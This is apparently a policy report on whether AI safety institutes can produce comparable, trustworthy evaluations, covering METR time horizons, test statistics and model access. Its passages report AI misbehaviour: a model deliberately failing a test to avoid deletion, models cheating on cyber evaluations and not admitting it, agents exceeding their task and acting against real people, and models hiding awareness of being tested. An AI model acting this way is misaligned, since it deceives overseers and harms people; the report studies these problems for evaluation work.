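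The teams also found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. A better agent could have worked around these faults, but some of the failures may be due more to the test than to the model. Two institutes that share the same faulty environment would get matching but wrong scores.

### What the institutes have agreed on

On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, which its members had discussed in San Diego two months earlier. The AI Security Institute lists them. In short, evaluators should:

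1. decide what they want to find out before they design the test
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
3. choose between testing a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly
4. check the quality of the results, for instance by reading what the model wrote
5. report each evaluation separately
6. make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists
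7. state the uncertainty and make the test realistic enough for the results to apply outside it
8. consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures

Several of these reflect the experience of the joint exercises. The third would have let readers see why the SQuAD scores differed, and the seventh would have required Singapore to publish a margin. But two institutes could follow all eight and still get different scores, because none of them specifies a prompt, a limit on text or a way of marking answers.

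Members couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to publish when details of a test might help someone misuse a model. They also left open whether every test should be based on a theory of how the ability being tested could cause harm.

The American account of the agreement is more political. NIST, the US standards institute that houses the American AI testers, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the testers take part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. But a Chinese or Indian laboratory would have no need to object to any of the eight points.

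The best-practice guide the Network released in Seoul in July 2026 is much more specific. It distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators grade them. Evaluators comparing results should always use the same grading, but they may use different prompts to find the best each model can do. Under that rule, the American and British reading scores were both legitimate, but anyone comparing them would have to mention the prompts.

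The guide also deals with most of the causes of disagreement that the exercises had uncovered. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to:

- record the exact version of the model and of the code they used
- start with a small run and compare the results with published scores, in case the model is running in a damaged form
- report the uncertainty of each result, for example as a standard error or a confidence interval

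The guide also calls for evaluators to check AI judges against human graders, but it does not specify how closely the two must match, or how far apart two institutes' scores may be before somebody investigates. Measurement laboratories have a numerical threshold for investigating differences between their results, and the Network could adopt one too. It would first need margins of error that include the effects of testing method, or nearly every comparison would exceed the threshold.

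The guide covers only automatically graded tests that someone else has already written. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents and safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and tests that need an expert to judge the answers. The second joint exercise was largely about safeguards and the third was about agents, so the institutes' agreed method fits the simple tests of 2024 better than their later joint work. The Network does say that much of its advice also applies to agents.

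### Who designs the tests and who runs them

In a key comparison, each laboratory shows that it can make a measurement by making it itself. The Network's exercises gave only some members that chance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten members did. The table shows in how many of the three exercises each institute had each role. Leading an exercise, or part of one, also counts as designing it.

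| Institute | Led | Designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Singapore and Britain ran models in every exercise. The United States ran them in the 2024 pilot, played a small part in the second exercise and did not join the third.

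Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. For the third, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own system and graded them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya took part without gaining much control, and that it had no documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools later.

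The AI judges in the third exercise reportedly did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the Network, and Kenya's institute didn't run the judges, so the people most likely to notice the judges' mistakes in these languages had the least say over how the judges worked. This division of work didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, since AI models generally do worse in languages that appear less often in their training data.

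Money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and had a role much like Kenya's. Its staff translated and graded text in Cantonese and Farsi, and no report mentions them running a model. They may have preferred to specialise. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and Adan and colleagues treat a missing role as unreported rather than absent. For the pilot, the reports name only the three leaders, so the other seven members could not have scored higher than two.

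Dividing the work is efficient, and a language test needs people who speak the language. But this division gives governments little evidence about whether the institutes would get the same result independently. The three joint exercises don't show, for example, whether Canada's institute could confirm a British score. By October 2026 the Network had published no fourth exercise, and only the 2024 pilot had compared three institutes' scores on the same tests.

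## Can AI tests support a firm statement about what a model can and cannot do?

Even if the institutes fixed the problems with their joint exercises and always got the same scores, a minister who read that a model had solved 60% of a set of tasks would still have to work out what it could do for a criminal, an army or a drug company. AI ability has no natural unit of measurement, and a model that fails a test may succeed with better tools. Models can also recognise tests or cheat on them, and the developer may replace a model within months.

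### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known attempt at a unit of AI capability comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

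METR estimates a time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and cyber-security. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. Staff connect the model to tools and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks.
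3. The model attempts each of the remaining tasks six times, and staff check the attempts for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, a model would succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. These values roughly match METR's February 2026 measurements of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore fail about a fifth of the tasks that take a person just over an hour.

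On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The researchers had added longer tasks because METR considered any result above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable.

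The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with answers that testers can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Could governments adopt the time horizon as a unit?

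The IAEA can use a significant quantity of plutonium as a yardstick because 8 kg is the same amount on any accurate scale. A time horizon depends much more on choices that the testers make. METR (2026) examined several of these choices in March, using the old tasks:

| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks to include | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Which curve to fit | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
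| Whether to leave out tasks that are public | 12 hours down to 7 for Claude Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for other models |
| Whether to correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The human times are rough estimates. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, so a task listed at six hours based on one attempt might take two. METR had also just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised some recent results by up to about a fifth.

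METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by five hours when METR left out the public tasks, because the model had done extremely well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. In January, when METR (2026) increased its task set from 170 to 228, its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

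The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts. Taking account of people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's own corrections mostly lowered them.

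At the current pace, models improve by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. Two institutes that timed different people could therefore get results for the same model that differ by as much as the expected gap between two models released four months apart.

Equal steps in the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses 26 models and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI has this problem. Lewis notes that one more point on a test may reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one, unlike one degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of extra heat. Test scores can therefore show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

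This objection weakens a forecast more than a legal limit, because a government that wants extra security for any model above a certain horizon only needs to know which models are above it.

A harder problem is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of models' time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the horizons from models' scores on a different index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

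None of this rules out an agreed unit, because units can be arbitrary. Until 2019 a kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Governments could define the time horizon by a fixed list of tasks, the time each task takes a human, and the curve to fit to a model's results. They would have to keep most of the tasks secret, as METR does, or developers could train models on them. Every other government would have to trust whoever kept the list. Governments would also need a new list once models could do nearly all the tasks.

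The result would be a usable unit of programming ability, but not yet of danger. The IAEA chose 8 kg because a bomb requires roughly that much. Nobody has established how long a time horizon a model must have before it can, for example, shut down a power grid.

### What a failed test proves

If a model completes a task, it can do that task under the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret.

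Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 2.95%, so a tester can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. In general, the upper limit after *n* attempts with no success is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The tester needs about 300 attempts to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

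A success rate of 1% may still be dangerous. A model with that rate has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test. A criminal who can make 300 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. METR examined the results of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always fails provides almost no information about how it will do on the next task. If a tester runs 20 tasks five times each and sees no success, the evidence may be closer to that from 20 independent trials than from 100. With 20 trials, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14%,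 instead of 3% with 100.

Even a perfect calculation applies only to the model version, instructions, tools and budget used in the test. If testers forgot to give the model a tool it needed, it might fail 3,000 times and then succeed immediately once given it. Weak elicitation doesn't show up in the statistics, because the same weakness affects every attempt.

A model could also fail on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR looked for this behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-5 by using AI to review the model's written reasoning and having OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to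 be deliberately underperforming.

### Counting centrifuges

Some people think an "IAEA for AI" would not work because it is too hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of uranium. AI testers can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost adds that an inspector doesn't have to be as capable as what they inspect, but someone who tests for an ability may have to be. For example, a tester who can't judge an advanced proof may not notice that a model has produced one.

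But the IAEA can't prove absence either. It missed Iraq's secret programme, and Rost himself notes that Libya also enriched uranium in secret. Even for the broader conclusion, IAEA staff infer absence from incomplete evidence, as AI testers do.

The IAEA's inference is usually stronger, though, because its staff know a good deal about what to look for. A state that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either leaves traces, such as the dust that inspectors collect. Nobody has a comparable account of what traces an unused ability must leave inside a model.

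As a partial substitute, testers can divide a dangerous project into steps, much as the IAEA divides the route to a weapon. If a model can't carry out even the simple steps with generous help, it probably can't carry out the whole project alone. Failure on the simple steps is far better evidence of inability than failure on the whole project, where one small obstacle may have stopped the model.

The argument weakens as models improve, because they pass more of the simple steps and testers have to rely on failures at harder ones. Harder tasks also take more expert time to prepare. To time two experts on 50 tasks of 32 hours each, METR would need 3,200 hours of their time, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

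Testers can still make a firm statement if they word it narrowly. For example, they could write, "In 300 independent attempts with the tools listed, model M never completed the task. If its success rate in this set-up were above 1%, the chance of at least one success would have been at least 95%." An official could rely on that statement for the set-up tested, whereas "Model M cannot do the task" would be a claim about every set-up anyone might try.

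### When a model cheats

A model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a can of uranium weighs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. The model may also find a way to pass the test without doing the task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of this second problem, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. It examines cyber-security tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, and may attack only certain targets. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke the rules or took a shortcut the task was not meant to allow, such as searching the internet for the answer. AISI did not assume that the model intended to deceive anyone.

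Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI used another AI model to search a large number of transcripts for these attempts, and it treats the counts as minimums because that model probably missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the differences between models depend largely on how each developer trained them.

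Successful cheating that goes unnoticed inflates a model's score, so a success proves an ability only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. AISI manually reviews the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. It acknowledges that the review takes time and that cheating can invalidate a whole evaluation. Cheating significantly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

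Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A drug company can also misreport a trial, so regulators inspect the original records. AI testers have an advantage because they can keep a complete record of a model's actions. But there is a lot of material to review, and a clever enough shortcut could look like legitimate work to both the human reviewers and the AI monitor.

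Models' behaviour has also forced testers to change the tests. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October it had resumed most of its work, with live monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access. AISI had originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. The new controls are sensible, but a model that fails under them might succeed without them, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

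### When a model knows it is in a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to recognise the test, but AI models have become good at recognising tests without anyone trying to teach them to.

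AISI published its latest results on evaluation awareness on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it breaks rules when it has the chance.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without being sure of it, and it might have behaved the same way in either case. Still, an evaluator who sees good behaviour in such a test can't easily tell whether the model would behave as well in ordinary use.

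Earlier results suggest that models also usually don't disclose it when they recognize an evaluation. According to IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% and 96% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that awareness rose from one model to the other.

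Test awareness does less damage to a capability evaluation, because a model can't solve a difficult programming problem just by knowing that it is a test. Awareness still matters if it leads the model to try less hard. METR's best evidence on this for GPT-5 came partly from the model's written reasoning. That evidence is less reliable if models leave out important thoughts, as they often did when they cheated in AISI's study.

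Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, or study how people use a model after its release. The second method is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road, but it comes too late for a government that wants to know about a dangerous ability before release.

### How long a finding stays useful

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the best time horizon would rise by less than 10% in that time. Governments usually take much longer to agree on anything, and the growth in between could be very large:

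| Time that passes | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth at half that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 3 times | About 1.8 times |
| 1 year | About 10 times | About 3 times |
| 3 years | About 1,000 times (ten doublings) | 32 times |

These figures extrapolate a trend, and the last row shouldn't be read as a forecast. A thousandfold rise from 27 hours would mean tasks that take a person more than 13 working years, and nobody has a set of such tasks to test models on. The trend also comes mostly from programming and similar work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

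Progress could also be faster than the table suggests, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that one developer's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But even at half the current speed, models' horizons would grow 32-fold over a three-year process.

AI institutes don't have years to agree on whether a particular model is dangerous, but slow agreement does less harm when the subject is method. The ICH could spend five years revising its guideline on clinical trials because what makes a trial well run changes little in that time. AI institutes could likewise take years to agree on how to state uncertainty or check for cheating.

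A finding about one fixed version of a model stays true when a better model appears, but it becomes less useful because fewer people use that version. Its replacement may also go untested for some time. METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a new model late or not at all. Its list of results had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

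Findings that a model failed at a task become outdated sooner than findings that it succeeded. A version that found a flaw in a bank's software in March can presumably still do so in September with the same set-up, but one that failed may succeed by then because somebody has written a tool that helps it. Testers can't prevent this for a model that anyone can download, because anyone with a copy can keep adding tools and training.

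One remedy is an expiry date, which would work rather like the IAEA's timeliness goals. Testers could set one for broad claims, such as that no public model can do a certain task. If horizons double every *D* months and a government will tolerate growth by a factor of *g*, the finding should last:

D × log₂(g) months

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a tolerance of 50% growth, the finding would expire after 3.6 × 0.58, or about two months. With a tolerance of 100%, it would expire after 3.6 months. A government that still relied on the finding after that date would at least know it was old. But short expiry dates would require frequent retesting, and an institute with a small staff could spend most of its time repeating old tests instead of designing harder ones.

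For a particular model, a retest rule might work better. Rost describes how a company that makes a medical device containing AI can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for which changes it may make freely and which require a new review. A developer and a testing institute could make a similar plan. Changing the layout of a chat window would not require a new test, but further training, adding a new tool or letting the model reason for much longer would.

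The cases in between are hard because a little extra training might greatly change one ability without affecting the rest. The institute could rerun a small, secret sample of tasks after every update and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores changed by more than chance would explain.

A retest rule also depends on testers learning about changes. Some FAA engineers did not learn that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model overnight without renaming it, so an institute might have to rerun its sample at irregular intervals even when the company has announced no change.

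## Who gets access to the models, and who controls what testers may publish?

During 2026, AI companies and the US government limited institutes' access to models and their freedom to publish test results. An institute needs access to a model to retest it, and a foreign government can use the result only if the institute is free to publish it.

### Four kinds of access

Anyone can pay to use a commercial model through its public interface. That is enough to learn what ordinary customers can do with it, but not how dangerous it might be. If a tester asks for help with a weapon, the model will usually refuse or a separate filter will block its answer, so the tester learns only that the safeguards worked that time. To measure how much the model could help, the tester needs a version with the safeguards turned off.

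| Access | What the tester can do | What a finding could state |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests like any customer | What ordinary users can get from the model |
| Version without safeguards | Ask for dangerous help without a refusal | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards |
| Model internals | Read its unedited reasoning, train it further, study the signals inside it | Whether the model seemed to be holding back |
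| Company records | See internal test scores and training data, interview staff | How fast the company's models are improving, and why |

A tester can have access to a company's records without having full access to its models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR later studied research at Anthropic and saw unusually detailed company records, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. A tester who sees only records is like a nuclear inspector who audits a uranium store's books without examining the uranium.

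### The American framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

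OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. Developers had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company that has seen the government pull a rival's best models from the market has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request.

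In August the administration decided not to publish the framework, and The Information reported in early November that it was still refusing to release information about it. This makes American testing much less useful to anyone else. If the US government examines a model and lets the developer release it, an official in Tokyo doesn't know which tests the Americans ran, on which version, or what result would have worried them. Drug regulators, by contrast, publish their common guidelines in both draft and final form.

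### The request to hold models back from Britain

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It followed the launch on 22 September of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

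The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico a simpler reason, also quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026): "they're American companies". The official said the US followed this policy with every new frontier model.

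The security argument has some force before a release, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in government networks, and defenders need time to repair them. The argument is weaker after the release, since attackers can then use the model too.

It is less clear who complied. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before he published, and the claim that AISI would not get the models rests on Politico's unnamed sources. According to the same article, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

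The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Better evidence came on 2 December, when AISI published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic had therefore given AISI at least one new model early, though this doesn't show whether OpenAI did the same.

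The dispute was public for less than three weeks, but it showed how easily a government can cut off a foreign tester. AISI has no legal right to see any company's model, so the White House only had to ask two companies to cut off its access. Any other government that planned to rely on British results would have lost them too. A treaty duty doesn't guarantee access either. Iran refused access despite having such a duty, but it had to refuse openly, and the IAEA could report it.

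### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the nearest thing to an outside finding on whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

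They saw material of a kind that AI companies guard closely. According to a passage from METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this material included figures on each main stage of training, the computing power used for it, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published figures vary a good deal:

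| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR suggested that the figure in the last row is lower because Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or because its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before. It omitted the qualifier "well-specified tasks", which excludes much of what researchers do.

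METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, according to Lorica, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

An outsider can't reproduce this result from public models, because the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

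The public can't see most of the other evidence either. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. The missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress, so readers know that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but not where or how thoroughly it looked.

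Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much people can build on the one public number. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She reasons that better research methods account for only part of a model's improvement, so if overall progress has doubled while computing power grows as before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computer experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each:

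speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

The speed-up in researchers' work is then between 2² and 3², or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first and need more and more help to keep up the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. But squaring magnifies any error in the starting point. Starting from 1.4, the figure for all developers, instead of 2 lowers the result from four times to about two. Readers would need the evidence that Anthropic removed to judge which starting point to trust.

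### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic had published its own risk report in August, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

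The factor of two matters because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy uses it in the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

The margin of error is so wide that 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result. The measurement couldn't show whether there had been a doubling, so Anthropic's wording decided what readers believed. An IPCC author with the same data might have written that a doubling was "about as likely as not", which would have alerted readers without claiming too much.

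In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

Anthropic's position changed within about a week. In early November, in a filing with the US securities regulator before selling shares, it stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra cited METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

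Anthropic and its outside examiners had thus reached similar conclusions in somewhat different ways. The policy allows the company to act on an expectation, which is sensible for a warning because waiting for proof would delay it. But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, especially when it concerns a model they have not seen.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

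METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Readers who know about the veto still can't tell whether a company has blocked other, harsher reviews.

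A reviewer who only reads documents can still find real faults. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, it noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small to be much evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed, so another government that accepted the company's conclusion would have been right partly by luck.

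On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Anthropic compared the six people who received it to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

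For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the conclusions depended on it. The October review was published in full, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence because METR had seen far more that the company wanted to hide. METR's right to disclose the gaps was important because it let readers at least judge how much they were taking on trust.

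OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction, because a broad finding about the best models may stay useful for only a couple of months, and the delay could last that long.

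AI evaluators are less independent than bank examiners. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. But they still depend on it for access, and a group that writes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. Laws that require outside audits would reduce that worry, and so would having several companies to examine, as METR now does.

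### How good is the case for secrecy?

Some secrecy is easy to justify. If a model's transcript shows how to break into a hospital's network, publishing it in full would help attackers. Testers also have to hide their tasks from developers. In both cases a second institute can usually get the details privately, so the public loses little.

Each tester with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and called both incidents near-misses. If ten national institutes each held a copy of an unreleased model, thieves could target the one with the weakest security. This is a good reason to keep the model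 on the developer's computers and let testers use it there, but it doesn't justify hiding the results.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's business, but people who think a faster race is more dangerous could also defend it on safety grounds. A reader can't tell which motive led to a particular deletion. The argument also has no obvious limit, because almost anything that explains why a company is improving quickly would interest its rivals. The public would therefore see less of the evidence as the acceleration became more alarming.

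In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for openness. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Evaluators therefore have to use a lot of judgement, which other experts can't test or turn into a standard unless they see what it was based on.

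The November assessment supports her point. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second team might well have read it differently. The FDA and EMA differed over the lecanemab trial, and they could disagree usefully because both had the trial file.

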